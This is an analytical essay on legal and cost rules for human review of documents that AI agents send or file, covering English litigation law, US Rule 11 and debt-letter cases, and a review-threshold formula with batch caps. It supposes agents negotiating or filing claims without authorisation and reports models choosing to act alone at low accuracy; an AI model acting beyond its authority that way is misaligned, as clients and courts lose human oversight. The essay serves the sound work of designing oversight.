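The Act probably doesn't require a lawyer for the plumber's payment reminder or letter before action. The parties in *Mazur* didn't dispute that pre-litigation work and correspondence with an opponent are unlikely to count as the conduct of litigation, which is the reserved activity. Filing the claim clearly counts as conducting litigation. Requesting default judgment probably does too, because it is a formal step in the case, though the court declined to give a complete list of what counts.

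As a party, the plumber could also file the claim himself, but he can't pass that right on to an unauthorised helper. In *Ndole* (2018), a company served a claim form for a claimant that had no solicitor. The Court of Appeal held that the company had acted unlawfully because it had taken responsibility for service, rather than just delivering the document. A business that sells plumbers a general-purpose agent, and whose software decides what to file and when, may therefore face a legal risk that a regulated firm like Garfield doesn't. Whether the seller has "assumed responsibility" would depend on the facts, and no court seems to have decided this for software.

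### Does the decision cover software?

*Mazur* was about human staff. The argument for extending it to software is that, if responsibility is what counts, a solicitor can be as responsible for a program's filing as for a clerk's. The SRA took much the same line in its warning notice of 17 August 2026, reminding firms that AI has no separate legal personality and that solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepared it. Garfield's founder, Philip Young, had gone further while the stricter High Court ruling still stood. In Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, he argued that his software "is not a person within the meaning of the Legal Services Act" and so cannot conduct litigation at all. The SRA's flow charts also suit software, since ordinary code will follow a chart more faithfully than an inattentive clerk.

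The best argument against extending *Mazur*'s approval of sampling to AI agents is that a person had already handled every claim in that case. Middleton drafted the form, looked at what he was filing and signed it. The court approved his supervisor's sampling as a second check on his judgment. If an agent drafts and files the claims and a solicitor samples one in twenty, sampling takes the place of that judgment, and the other nineteen may have had no human reader.

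Regulators also have more control over clerks than over language models. The 2007 Act lets them make rules for a firm's employees, and Goldsmith Bowers needed the SRA's permission before it hired Middleton because of an earlier suspension. Regulators can't suspend a language model, although the SRA can discipline the firm that uses it.

Young's point also makes the solicitor's position harder. If the software isn't a person, the solicitor is the only person who issued the claim. The court's reassurance about delegation to unauthorised people then doesn't obviously apply to her, because she used a tool and didn't delegate to anyone. She has to justify not reading the claim under her ordinary duties of competence and supervision.

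A responsible solicitor also can't be absent for too long. CILEX accepted that a solicitor can still be in charge of her staff's litigation during a week's holiday but not during a year's sabbatical. Lady Justice Andrews, agreeing with Birss, said the question was whether the unauthorised person was "in truth" acting on the solicitor's behalf. A solicitor who switched on an agent in January and never looked at its work again would struggle to show that she was still directing it in December.

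Under *Mazur*, therefore, a solicitor probably doesn't commit a crime merely because her firm's agent files a routine claim she hasn't read, but her supervision may still be inadequate. Before the appeal, the Law Society asked the SRA to clarify how the High Court ruling applied to AI, and CMS, a law firm, noted that statements of truth were among the uncertainties. According to the New Law Journal, the SRA's supervision guidance has addressed AI since June, but the Court of Appeal hasn't yet had to decide whether sampling an agent's claims is adequate.

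### Documents that need somebody's word

An English claim still needs a fixed gate because the Civil Procedure Rules require a statement of truth, in which someone verifies the claim form and particulars by stating that they believe the facts to be true. Either the party or a legal representative can sign, and anyone who signs without an honest belief in the facts risks proceedings for contempt of court. The definition of legal representative includes a solicitor's employee, so Middleton could sign despite having no practising certificate. An agent can't sign because it is neither a party nor an employee and has no belief to state.

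After *Mazur*, the solicitor may not have to read every routine claim, but someone must still vouch for the facts in each one. For the plumber's claim, that person can be the plumber, since he knows whether he fixed the boiler. If the agent types his name in the signature box because of a general instruction to "chase everything overdue", he hasn't confirmed the facts of that claim. An approval step that lets him sign two hundred claims with one click has much the same weakness.

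A lawyer must also check documents that cite case law. In the August notice, the SRA told solicitors to make sure that every authority they cite to a court is genuine, relevant and verifiable, and supports the argument. The SRA relied on *Ayinde*, a 2025 High Court judgment on fabricated citations, in which the court reminded lawyers that they must verify the content of their submissions and are personally responsible for its accuracy. Supervisors can also breach the rules if a junior's false citations reach the court without adequate review. The SRA also asks for a "proportionate, risk-based approach" in the notice, so it doesn't impose the same check on a payment reminder, which has no authorities to verify.

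The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, consulted on witness statements in its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), and published its final report on 29 October 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026) explains that the Council wants witnesses of fact to declare that AI "has not generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements. "Influenced" includes affecting how somebody selects or analyses the material, and Lewis Silkin worries that this could catch sensible uses such as putting interview notes in chronological order.

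The proposal could be awkward for services that prepare whole cases. The papers for Garfield's first trial win included four witness statements. A witness could hardly make the proposed declaration if an agent had drafted her statement. Careful reading or human approval afterwards wouldn't solve the problem, because the proposal aims to keep the evidence in the witness's own words from the start. But most of the ordinary rules on evidence don't apply to small claims, so the effect on Garfield depends on how the rule-makers draft the change.

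The Council would let expert witnesses use AI but require them to declare and explain any use that shaped the substance of their reports. Lewis Silkin gives the example of *Cornwall Council v M*, a 2026 family case in which an expert said she had reviewed and verified all the AI-assisted content. Her report still contained the AI's comments on its own drafting, including a remark that this version was "more likely to withstand cross-examination". The judge felt unable to place significant weight on her evidence, partly for that reason.

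Under the Council's recommendations, lawyers would not have to declare AI use in statements of case or skeleton arguments (the written outlines of their submissions), since they are already responsible for both. The Council also recommended a new Practice Direction (official instructions that supplement the court rules) for lawyers and people who represent themselves, and called for urgent work on guidance for people who represent themselves. None of this is in force, and the committee that writes the civil procedure rules still has to decide what to adopt.

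Contracts face fewer restrictions, and no general rule in England and Wales requires a lawyer to read a non-disclosure agreement before a company signs it. Preparing documents that transfer land is a separate reserved activity. The 2007 Act allows supervised staff to do this work, but the exemption applies to an "individual", a word that doesn't naturally describe software. For an ordinary commercial contract, the check in practice is review by whoever has authority to bind the company. An agent can send a contract to both sides for signature without removing that check, provided its own side's signatory reads the document and the agent can't sign for her.

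### What a signature certifies in an American federal court

Federal courts in the United States attach the duty to the person who signs. Rule 11(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer of record to sign every pleading, written motion and other paper, or the party to sign if she has no lawyer. Under Rule 11(b), anyone who presents a paper to the court, whether by signing, filing, submitting or later relying on it, certifies four things to the best of her knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances":

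- She isn't presenting it for an improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
- Existing law, or a non-frivolous argument for changing it, supports the legal contentions.
- The factual contentions have evidentiary support, or she has specifically identified them as likely to have it after further investigation.
- Her denials of the other side's facts rest on the evidence, or reasonably on a lack of information.

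A lawyer who makes a reasonable inquiry and still gets a date wrong hasn't broken Rule 11. But a lawyer who makes no inquiry has little defense if the agent invented the facts. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court described the signer's responsibility as "personal, nondelegable". Under a 1993 amendment, firms ordinarily share liability with their lawyers, but the signer is still responsible.

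Under Rule 5(d), an electronic filing in federal court made through a lawyer's account, with her name in the signature block, counts as signed by her if she authorised it. Suppose a lawyer gives an agent her login and tells it to file collection claims as they fall due. If that standing instruction authorises each filing, she has certified under Rule 11 that she made a reasonable inquiry into claims she has never seen. If it doesn't, the papers are unsigned, and the court must strike them unless she promptly fixes the omission. Either way, she needs to review each document before the agent files it. The text of Rule 11 doesn't exempt routine papers, although a reasonable inquiry may be shorter for a simple claim.

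Rule 11 doesn't specify who checks the citations, and lawyers have traditionally given much of that work to paralegals. A July 2026 ruling on cite-checking by a lawyer rather than a paralegal suggests that at least some judges now care who does it. A firm that files in federal court would be prudent to have a lawyer open the cited cases, and to record which lawyer did it.

### Professional guidance on AI and agents

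Outside court, American lawyers have more discretion. Under Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in July 2024, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read every one if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. She remains fully responsible for the result.

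That is a form of sampling, but the summaries in the example go to the lawyer, who can still notice that something looks wrong before she uses them. The ABA was stricter about work that leaves the firm. It told lawyers to review AI output, including analysis and citations, before submitting it to a court, and said they may not rely on AI alone to advise clients or negotiate their claims. An agent that counters a debtor's £1,500 offer with £1,800, without a lawyer or a specific instruction from the client, looks very much like AI negotiating alone.

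ABA Opinion 512 is mostly about systems that give a lawyer text, and it offers little guidance on software that can also send documents. State bars have begun to fill the gap. California's 2026 guidance specifically covers agentic systems, and Alabama and Oregon have issued formal opinions (2026-01 and 2026-208, respectively). ABA opinions are advisory, and lawyers must follow the rules of the state that licensed them, so a firm with offices in several states shouldn't assume that an approach based on Opinion 512 will be enough in all of them.

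The question of who is responsible is more settled. The ABA's model rules require lawyers to supervise non-lawyers who help them, and in 2012 the ABA changed the title of the relevant rule from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance", partly to include outside services as well as employees. American and English regulators therefore reach the same conclusion in different ways. A lawyer may be able to sue a vendor over a bad product, but she can't transfer her professional duties to the vendor.

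### The lawyer who signed a million letters

American courts dealt with mass-produced legal documents long before AI. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act prohibits a debt collector from falsely implying that a letter comes from a lawyer. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, considered letters bearing the printed signature of Philip Jackson, a lawyer who worked part-time for a collection agency. The agency sent about a million such letters a year, and Christ Clomon received several about a debt of $9.42. Jackson had approved the standard wording, but he didn't review the debtors' files or see the individual letters.

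The court held that the letters were misleading because the signature implied that a lawyer had considered Clomon's case and decided to write to him. Later courts call the requirement "meaningful attorney involvement". The letters would have been unlawful even if they contained no mistakes and Clomon owed exactly $9.42. An agent that makes no errors could still break this rule, so a scored gate is the wrong control for it.

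A firm can avoid the problem by disclosing that no lawyer reviewed the matter. In *Greco v. Trauner, Cohen & Thomas* (2005), the same court accepted a letter on a law firm's letterhead because it clearly stated that no lawyer had personally reviewed the debtor's account. But the disclaimer has to be easy to see. In *Lesher v. Law Offices of Mitchell N. Kay* (2011), another federal appeals court ruled against a firm that had put its disclaimer on the back of the page.

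The same issue arises when a lawyer reviews a document very quickly. In 2014, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued the Georgia law firm Frederick J. Hanna & Associates. It alleged that the firm had filed more than 350,000 collection suits in the state over about four years, that one lawyer had signed over 130,000 of them in two years (about 260 every working day), and that the firm expected its lawyers to spend less than a minute on each. The firm agreed in 2015 to pay $3.1 million, so no trial tested these figures. In *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler*, a New Jersey case, the lawyer had spent about four seconds on the complaint and had reviewed 673 that day. The trial judge found a violation, but an appeals court set the decision aside in 2016 because the judge hadn't first decided whether Bock had suffered the kind of harm that allows a person to sue in federal court.

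The statute still contains the ban, and *Clomon* appears to remain good law, but enforcement is less certain. In 2018 the CFPB lost a case against another collection firm, Weltman, Weinberg & Reis, because the court found that the firm's lawyers had been meaningfully involved. In 2020 the Bureau dropped a proposal that would have defined how much involvement was enough for court papers, and it has cut back its enforcement work since 2025. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* also made it harder for people to sue in federal court over a legal violation that did them no concrete harm. Private claims are still possible, and a firm that sends huge numbers of nearly identical letters is an attractive target for a class action.

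The rule covers only consumer debts, and generally doesn't apply to a business that collects its own debts in its own name. An American plumber whose agent sends his customers payment reminders would usually fall outside it, but a law firm whose agent sends the same reminder on its letterhead could fall within it. England has no direct equivalent, although the SRA's codes prohibit solicitors from misleading anyone, which might cover a letter that falsely implies a solicitor has considered the debt.

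### Does every output need a human reader?

The day after the SRA's notice, Sir Geoffrey Vos gave a lecture in Sydney, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (Vos, 2026). Vos is Master of the Rolls, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales, and was one of the three judges in *Mazur*. He said the first rule of using AI in the legal process is that nobody should use any of its work product without human checking. A lecture isn't law, and the guidance he quoted in support is for judges. But Vos accepted sampling for clerks in March and seemed to rule it out for AI in August, which should concern a solicitor who intends to let an agent file claims unread.

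In the same lecture, Vos warned against "illogically holding AI to a different standard" from people. That warning is hard to reconcile with his rule on checking if the rule means that a lawyer must read every document, because a solicitor may review only a sample of an experienced clerk's work. The two fit together better if any competent person can do the checking. The clerk would then check a claim the AI has drafted, as he would check his own, and the solicitor would supervise the clerk. On that reading, Vos's rule is consistent with *Mazur* but rules out an agent whose work nobody checks.

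One objection is that requiring a person to read every payment reminder defeats the purpose of the agent, which would then only draft. For small debts, the lawyer's time may cost more than the claim justifies, and the plumber may write off the £2,000. Vos wants AI to reduce costs and widen access to justice. Another objection is to relying on reading as the safeguard at all. Eleonora Dimitrova, a law graduate, argued in *SRA supervision and AI* (2026), a guest post for Legal Futures, that output checking "is not a primary control". She expects the SRA to ask why a firm chose a system and which risks it identified beforehand, and to care less about whether somebody looked at a particular letter. Her prediction is not SRA policy, but it fits a regulator that sets outcomes and lets firms decide how to meet them.

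The objection is persuasive for reminders but weak for court documents. A reminder usually needs no signature, cites no law and doesn't start a case, and the recipient can answer it by email. Requiring a lawyer to read every reminder would be expensive. At Hanna's volumes, she would have about two minutes for each, which is enough to sign a letter but not to look into the debt. A claim needs a signature so that somebody takes responsibility for the facts before the court uses its power against another person, who may end up with a default judgment against him. An agent that files without a responsible signer is faster only because it skips part of the job. If a lawyer must review each claim before filing, the agent can still read the invoices, calculate the interest, prepare the claim and watch the deadline, so it keeps most of its usefulness.

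A firm that wants fewer required reviews can also change the document. It can exclude case law, as Garfield does, or send a reminder in the client's name without implying that a lawyer has considered the debt. Each change removes the reason for a particular check, which is safer than skipping that check on an unchanged document.

The table applies these rules to common documents. Where it shows no fixed requirement for a lawyer to review a document before it goes out, the firm is still responsible for the document and must be able to justify how it supervises the agent.

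| Document | Fixed gate? | Review before sending |
|---|---|---|
| Payment reminder, England and Wales | No | The firm or business decides; sampling is defensible |
| Letter before action, England and Wales | No | The firm decides, with closer review if the debt looks disputed |
| Claim form and particulars, England and Wales | Yes | The client or a legal representative confirms the facts and signs; a solicitor supervises but need not approve every routine claim |
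| Request for default judgment, England and Wales | Not under *Mazur* | A solicitor supervises; a person should at least confirm that the debt is still unpaid |
| Skeleton argument or other submission citing cases | Yes | A lawyer verifies every authority and the argument it supports |
| Witness statement | Yes | The witness confirms that the evidence is true and her own; the proposed declaration would restrict AI drafting |
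| Expert report | Yes | The expert checks the substance; the proposed declaration would cover significant AI use |
| US federal pleading or motion | Yes | The signing lawyer, or a party without one, makes a reasonable inquiry into facts and law |
| US consumer debt letter in a lawyer's name | Yes, unless a clear disclaimer applies | A lawyer considers the individual debtor's file |
| Legal advice or settlement offer from a US law firm | Yes, under ABA Opinion 512 | A lawyer exercises her own judgment |
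| Ordinary commercial contract | No general legal rule | Someone with authority to bind the company reads it before signing; legal review depends on value and risk |

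## How is a threshold for human review calculated?

In England and Wales, a firm can decide for itself whether anyone reads a payment reminder before it goes out. One way to decide is to review a reminder only if the review would prevent more loss, on average, than it costs. The review threshold for a scored gate is the error probability at which the average loss prevented equals the cost of the review.

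### Chow's rule

The idea of a review threshold comes from machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can classify a smudged digit or reject it and leave it to a clerk. Chow (1957) treated this choice as a statistical problem and gave a weight to each type of error, to rejections and to correct readings. A later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), set out the best rejection rule and the trade-off between errors and rejections. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) state that the machine should abstain when the expected loss from its answer exceeds the loss from abstaining. If a misread digit costs £5 and a clerk's check costs 50p, the clerk should see every digit that the machine has more than a 10% chance of misreading.

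*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the same rule to AI agents. An agent should act alone only if its chance of error is no higher than the cost of asking a person divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as asking, the threshold is a 25% chance of error.

This version assumes that the reviewer is always right and that an error costs the full amount once the agent has acted. Neither assumption fits legal letters, because reviewers miss errors and a firm can sometimes withdraw a letter before it does much harm.

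### The formula for a document that has to be sent

Let p be the probability that a document contains a harmful error, and L the loss if the error goes out and nobody does anything about it. With probability q, somebody notices in time to attempt recall, which removes a share r of the loss but costs k. The average cost of an error that goes out, N, is therefore:

N = (1 − q) × L + q × (L − rL + k) = L − q(rL − k)

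If recall would cost more than it saves, a sensible firm won't attempt it, and N is just L.

An unread document costs p × N on average. A review costs c, which includes the reviewer's time and any harm from the delay. The reviewer catches a share d of the harmful errors (the detection rate) and misses the rest, so a reviewed document costs c + p × (1 − d) × N. Review is the cheaper option when:

p × d × N > c

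The review threshold is therefore c / (d × N).

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a closely related formula for software that reads invoices and bank statements. In that formula, review is worthwhile when the probability that a field is correct is below 1 − r_H − c/L, where r_H is the chance that an error remains after review. The two formulas are the same if the reviewer catches a fixed share of errors and recall is impossible. The paper is purely theoretical, so it offers no evidence about what real reviewers catch.

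The table applies the formula to three documents, using invented figures. The court claim involves a bigger dispute than the plumber's £2,000 invoice.

| | Payment reminder | Letter before action | Court claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from an error (L) | £50 | £600 | £20,000 |
| Cost of review (c) | £10 | £10 | £40 |
| Detection rate (d) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of noticing in time (q) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
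| Share of loss that recall removes (r) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Cost of recall (k) | £5 | £50 | £1,000 |
| Average cost of an error that goes out (N) | £32.50 | £475 | £18,000 |
| Review threshold | 38% | 2.6% | 0.28% |

For the letter before action, recall would save £300 and cost £50, a net saving of £250. The firm gets that saving half the time, so on average it reduces the £600 loss by £125, to £475. When the letter contains an error, the reviewer prevents 80% of that loss, or £380. The threshold is therefore £10 divided by £380, or about 2.6%.

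Suppose a letter before action has a 5% chance of containing a harmful error. The expected cost is £23.75 if the letter goes out without review and £14.75 if someone reviews it, made up of £10 for the reviewer and £4.75 for errors the reviewer misses. If the chance of error is 1%, the expected cost is £4.75 without review and £10.95 with it, so the firm should let the agent send the letter without review.

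A person needs to review a reminder only if the chance that it is wrong is above one in three, and an agent with that error rate shouldn't be sending reminders at all. For a court claim, review is needed if the chance of error is above about one in 360. An agent that makes a harmful error in 1% of its documents could therefore send reminders and letters without review, but a person would have to review every claim.

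### What moves the threshold

| Change | Payment reminder | Letter before action | Court claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 2.6% | 0.28% |
| Detection rate falls to 0.4 | 77% | 5.3% | 0.56% |
| Detection rate falls to 0.2 | Review never pays | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| Loss halves | 71% | 5.0% | 0.54% |
| Loss doubles | 20% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| Recall is impossible | 25% | 2.1% | 0.25% |

Halving the detection rate doubles the threshold. A firm with careless reviewers should therefore send them fewer documents, because each review catches fewer errors. For the reminder, a reviewer who catches fewer than about 31% of errors isn't worth £10 even if every reminder is wrong. Sending the reminders unread then costs less than reviewing them, but both options are bad, so the firm should find a better reviewer or a better agent.

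Loss matters most because it varies far more than the other factors. A firm's reviewers might catch 40% of errors or 90%, but a wrong claim in this example costs 400 times as much as a wrong reminder. A rough estimate of the loss for each type of document is therefore more useful than a precise detection rate. A single threshold for everything an agent sends would be badly wrong for most of it.

A firm that improves its recall procedures can send more reminders without human review, but it shouldn't expect to review fewer claims, because recall makes hardly any difference to those.

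The firm doesn't need an exact value for p either, only whether it is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point about Chow's rule. If the machine may answer whenever it is more than 80% sure, it makes no difference whether it is 88% or 96% sure. Likewise, a letter before action goes to a person whether its risk is 5% or 15%. For a claim, though, whether a person reviews it depends on whether the risk is 0.2% or 0.4%, which is much harder to tell.

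Reviewers can also add mistakes, for example by changing a sum that was right. If a reviewer introduces mistakes into a share e of the correct documents, the threshold becomes (c/N + e) / (d + e). When e is one in a thousand, the claim's threshold rises from 0.28% to 0.40%, while the reminder's hardly changes.

A person can spend thirty seconds checking the name and the sum, or half an hour on the whole file, though this section has so far treated review as all or nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts in which each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error lost 10 hours. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saved time on average when more than 4.5% of drafts were defective. The reviewer caught 32% of the defective drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

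On those figures, a single lookup saves more time than it takes once the error rate exceeds 1.6% (3 minutes divided by 32% of 600). At 5%, the full check also saves time, but only 3 minutes per draft, compared with 6.6 for the single lookup. The test used 25 defective drafts at each level and no human reviewers, so the percentages are weak evidence about solicitors. Still, a quick check of the recipient and the sum may be worth a firm's time even if full review of its letters isn't.

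### Losses that are hard to price

The loss of legal professional privilege is hard to put a figure on, as is a judge's lasting distrust of a solicitor. One way round this is to use the formula in reverse, to find how much an error would have to cost to justify a review. If a claim has a 0.1% chance of a harmful error, a £40 review breaks even when an error costs £50,000 on average. A partner who can't say what a wrong claim would cost may still be able to say whether it would be worse than losing £50,000.

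The firm can also set a limit on errors without putting a price on them. For example, it might decide that at most one in 500 letters sent unread may contain a harmful error, and let the agent send as many unread letters as it can within that limit. Franc and colleagues proved that the best policy for this problem differs from Chow's rule only in how the cut-off is set. In both cases, the firm estimates the risk of each letter and sends every letter above a single cut-off to a reviewer.

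An overall limit can hide the errors that matter most, though. Lonkar gives a short proof that a weighted average score can always rank one system above another that does better on the one critical measure. An agent that gets very few dates wrong could stay under a limit on total errors while sending confidential letters to strangers. Lonkar proposes a separate maximum for each critical type of error, so that good results elsewhere can't offset too many errors of that type.

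For this calculation, d should be the share of the loss that reviewers prevent, rather than the share of mistakes they catch, because the loss in the formula is an average and some mistakes cost far more than others. Suppose 99 of every 100 wrong reminders cost £10 each and the other costs £4,010, which makes the average £50. If a reviewer catches all the £10 mistakes but never the £4,010 one, perhaps because the letter looks fine and the email address belongs to somebody else, the detection rate is 99%, but the reviews prevent less than a fifth of the loss.

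### Harm to people outside the firm

A firm will naturally estimate L from its own records, such as refunds, complaints and wasted hours, but these leave out customers' losses. For example, a customer who receives a threatening letter about a debt he has already paid may lose a day's work finding the receipt. If he is frightened into paying twice, the firm may even record a gain.

Suppose an error in a letter before action costs the firm £600 and the recipient another £1,400. If the firm counts both losses, £2,000 in total, and the other figures stay the same, the threshold falls from 2.6% to about 0.8%. An agent with a 1% error rate could send its letters without human review under the first threshold but not the second.

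The people who suffer most are often the least likely to complain, so the chance of noticing an error in time is probably lower for them. A firm that estimates both L and q from complaints will underestimate the harm twice. The formula can include other people's losses, but the firm has to choose to count them, and it saves money on reviews if it doesn't.

### When reviewers run out of time

The threshold assumes that a reviewer is available at the stated price. If more documents exceed the threshold than people can read, the firm should prioritise those where review saves the most on average, which may not be those most likely to be wrong. For example, at the invented figures above, reviewing a reminder with a 60% chance of error saves £5.60 on average, while reviewing a court claim with a 1% chance saves £104.

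*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that, with room for a fixed number of reviews, the cheapest policy is to review the cases with the largest expected saving and stop early if the saving reaches zero. If some documents take longer to read, the firm should rank them by saving per minute. *LEASH* (2026), a system that hands computer tasks from a weaker agent to a stronger one, instead sets its cut-offs so that a chosen share of tasks goes to the stronger agent. It uses only the ranking of its uncertainty scores. That works well enough when the tasks have similar stakes, but not for a queue that mixes reminders and claims.

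Each minute spent on one draft also delays all the others, so the loss from a minute of review grows with the queue. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models this with a threshold equal to the loss from delaying the queue, divided by the product of the reviewer's skill and the loss from a missed error. This is much the same formula, with c set by congestion. In the paper's worked case, risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens, and the threshold rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. The reviewer lets more doubtful drafts through just when there are more of them, and spends less time on those still worth reading. In the model, this is the reviewer's best response to the queue, not a result of laziness or carelessness.

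The numbers come from a simulation, but law firms also have busy periods, such as the end of a quarter, when finance teams send out their overdue invoices together. If congestion triples the cost of reading a letter before action, from £10 to £30, the threshold rises from 2.6% to 7.9%. Bartolucci and Vivo assume the team can't control when work arrives, but a firm can slow down its sending agent, since most reminders can wait until Monday.

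A deadline can raise the threshold. If a claim's limitation period ends tonight and waiting for a reviewer carries a 5% chance of losing a £2,000 debt, the delay adds an expected loss of £100 to the £40 cost of review, and the threshold rises from 0.28% to almost 1%.

### One fault in a thousand letters

The formula's most serious weakness is that it is applied to one document at a time. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 payment reminders, each with a 1% chance of a harmful error. That is far below the 38% threshold, so nobody reads any of them, and the expected loss is £325. If the errors are independent, about ten reminders are wrong, and more than twenty hardly ever are. But if the reminders all come from the same template, there may be a 99% chance that every one is right and a 1% chance that every one is wrong, at a cost of £32,500. The expected loss is still £325, so the formula gives the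 same result in both situations.

A shared fault also makes review much better value, because reading one letter can save all the others. Let s be the chance that the template is faulty and n the number of letters that use it. If a reviewer who reads one letter would spot the fault with probability d, the review pays when s × d × n × N exceeds c. The largest batch that should go out without anyone reading a sample letter is therefore:

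n = c / (s × d × N)

With a 1% chance of a faulty template, this gives a threshold of 38 reminders. For letters before action, the threshold is two, so somebody should read one letter before the agent sends a third.

Reading one letter may not be enough to catch an error. The mix-up between British and American dates, for example, can affect only 132 days in a year. A randomly chosen invoice has about a 36% chance of showing it, so a reviewer who spots 80% of visible errors would find this one only 29% of the time. Reading five letters raises that to about 82%. Lonkar warns of the same problem in testing, where invoices from one supplier's template aren't independent, and a tester who counts them as if they were will be too confident in the result.

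A reviewer can still miss the fault, so the firm also needs to limit the damage. The cap on the batch is M / L, where M is the most the firm is prepared to lose through one mistake. The formula uses L rather than N because, in the worst case, nobody notices the mistake until recall is useless. If M is £5,000, the agent may send at most 100 reminders or eight letters before action at a time. For court claims, where L is £20,000, the cap is below one, so a reviewer must read every claim before it is sent.

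The cap has to cover all letters that could share the same fault, counted together until recipients of the first ones have had time to complain. Otherwise, an agent that sends 100 reminders every ten minutes could stay within the cap each time and still send 600 in an hour, before the first customer has opened the email. Letters that two finance teams send from the same template on the same afternoon should also count as one batch, even though each team clicks send separately.

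Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, call similar limits, such as rate limits and budget caps, "Blast Radius Control". Such a cap doesn't depend on p, so it still works when the risk estimate is wrong. It also costs less than full review. Reading five reminders before each of ten batches of 100 costs £500, compared with £10,000 to read all 1,000.

Errors can also spread from one document to the next, as when a wrong date in the reminder reappears in the letter before action and then in the claim. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect to a simple cost model by making each unreviewed action more harmful as the share of unreviewed actions rises. Without this effect, the firm should review everything if the harm from an action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and nothing otherwise. The effect makes some review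 worthwhile even when the harm is smaller. In the worked cases, the firm should review about a fifth of an agent's actions when the average harm from an action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, and 92% when the harm is 80% of that cost. These results depend heavily on how fast errors are assumed to spread, which a firm would have to measure in its own files.

### Rules that combine several triggers

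Many designers of AI agents use a list of triggers instead of calculating a threshold. In Roitman's textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent escalates to a person if its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds what the agent may spend alone. *Think Before You Act* (2026) has a similar list of triggers: a rule forbids the action, the action is irreversible, or there is real doubt about whether it is allowed.

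Roitman's examples of irreversible actions include sending emails, so for a sending agent, the second trigger would stop nearly every document and the other two would almost never matter. The formula treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. If recall is impossible, the reminder's threshold drops from 38% to 25%, but almost every reminder is still sent without review, since being unable to recall a £50 mistake doesn't by itself justify paying £10 to check each one.

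The list has one advantage over the formula: it can stop an agent that is confidently wrong. Such an agent produces a low p, so under the formula it sends the document, but a trigger based on the type of action stops it. The firm can keep this protection without reading every reminder if the trigger combines irreversibility with size. Huang and Zhou do something like this when they sort actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. They also warn that people who receive too many approval requests start to approve them without reading, which would lower the detection rate for the documents that matter.

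For legal documents, the trigger for human review could be the loss that would remain after a successful recall, (1 − r) × L. In the invented examples, this is £10 for the reminder, £300 for the letter before action and £15,000 for the claim. With a limit of £500, a person would review every claim, but whether a person reviews the letters would still depend on their estimated risk.

Ordinary code should apply whichever rule a firm picks, because language models have their own cut-offs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films, with a stated accuracy for each prediction. GPT-5-mini tended to act alone unless that accuracy fell below roughly 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, tended to do so only above about 91%. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as asking raised its share of correct decisions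 only from 62.0% to 63.9%, though adding extended reasoning raised it to 78.8%. Newer models may do better, but once the system has an estimate of p, comparing it with c / (d × N) takes one line of code, so there is no reason to leave it to a model.

### Why legal duties come first

The calculation can't remove a review that the law requires. The formula multiplies the loss by the chance of an error, so an agent that never gets a fact wrong would never need review under it. But the duties behind a statement of truth and the *Clomon* letters apply even to a document with no mistakes.

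A firm might try to fix this by counting a breach of the duty as a separate error, with a probability of 100% and a loss equal to the likely penalty. Under the formula, the check would then be worth doing in most cases, but not when the expected penalty was small enough, for instance because nobody was likely to find out. Courts and regulators do not let a firm choose to breach its duty to the court and accept the penalty instead.

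The firm therefore applies the fixed gates required by law first, then the cap on batch size, and uses the threshold for the remaining decisions. The calculation can still add reviews to the legal minimum, which for the plumber's claim is his own confirmation of the facts. To decide whether a solicitor should also read the claim, the firm can use the formula with p as the chance that it contains a harmful error the plumber misses. If the agent makes a harmful error in 1% of claims and the plumber catches 60% of those, 0.4% of claims still contain one. That is above the 0.28% threshold calculated from the invented figures for the court claim, so the solicitor should read it too.

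## How can a system tell which documents need a person?

A scored gate needs an estimate of p, the chance that a document contains a harmful error. The firm has to infer p from how confident the model is, whether the document agrees with records outside the model, and whether the agent stops to ask. Each of these signals misses some errors, so the firm gains most by combining signals that miss different ones.

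### Three ways to measure a model's confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every token it could write next. If the provider reveals these probabilities, software can flag letters in which the model gave a low probability to the sum or the customer's name. This works best for short, fixed items. The probability of a whole sentence mostly reflects its wording, because sentences with the same meaning, such as "you owe £2,000" and "the balance is £2,000", split the probability between them. The check can also miss a wrong figure copied from an invoice, because the model may give it a probability close to 1.

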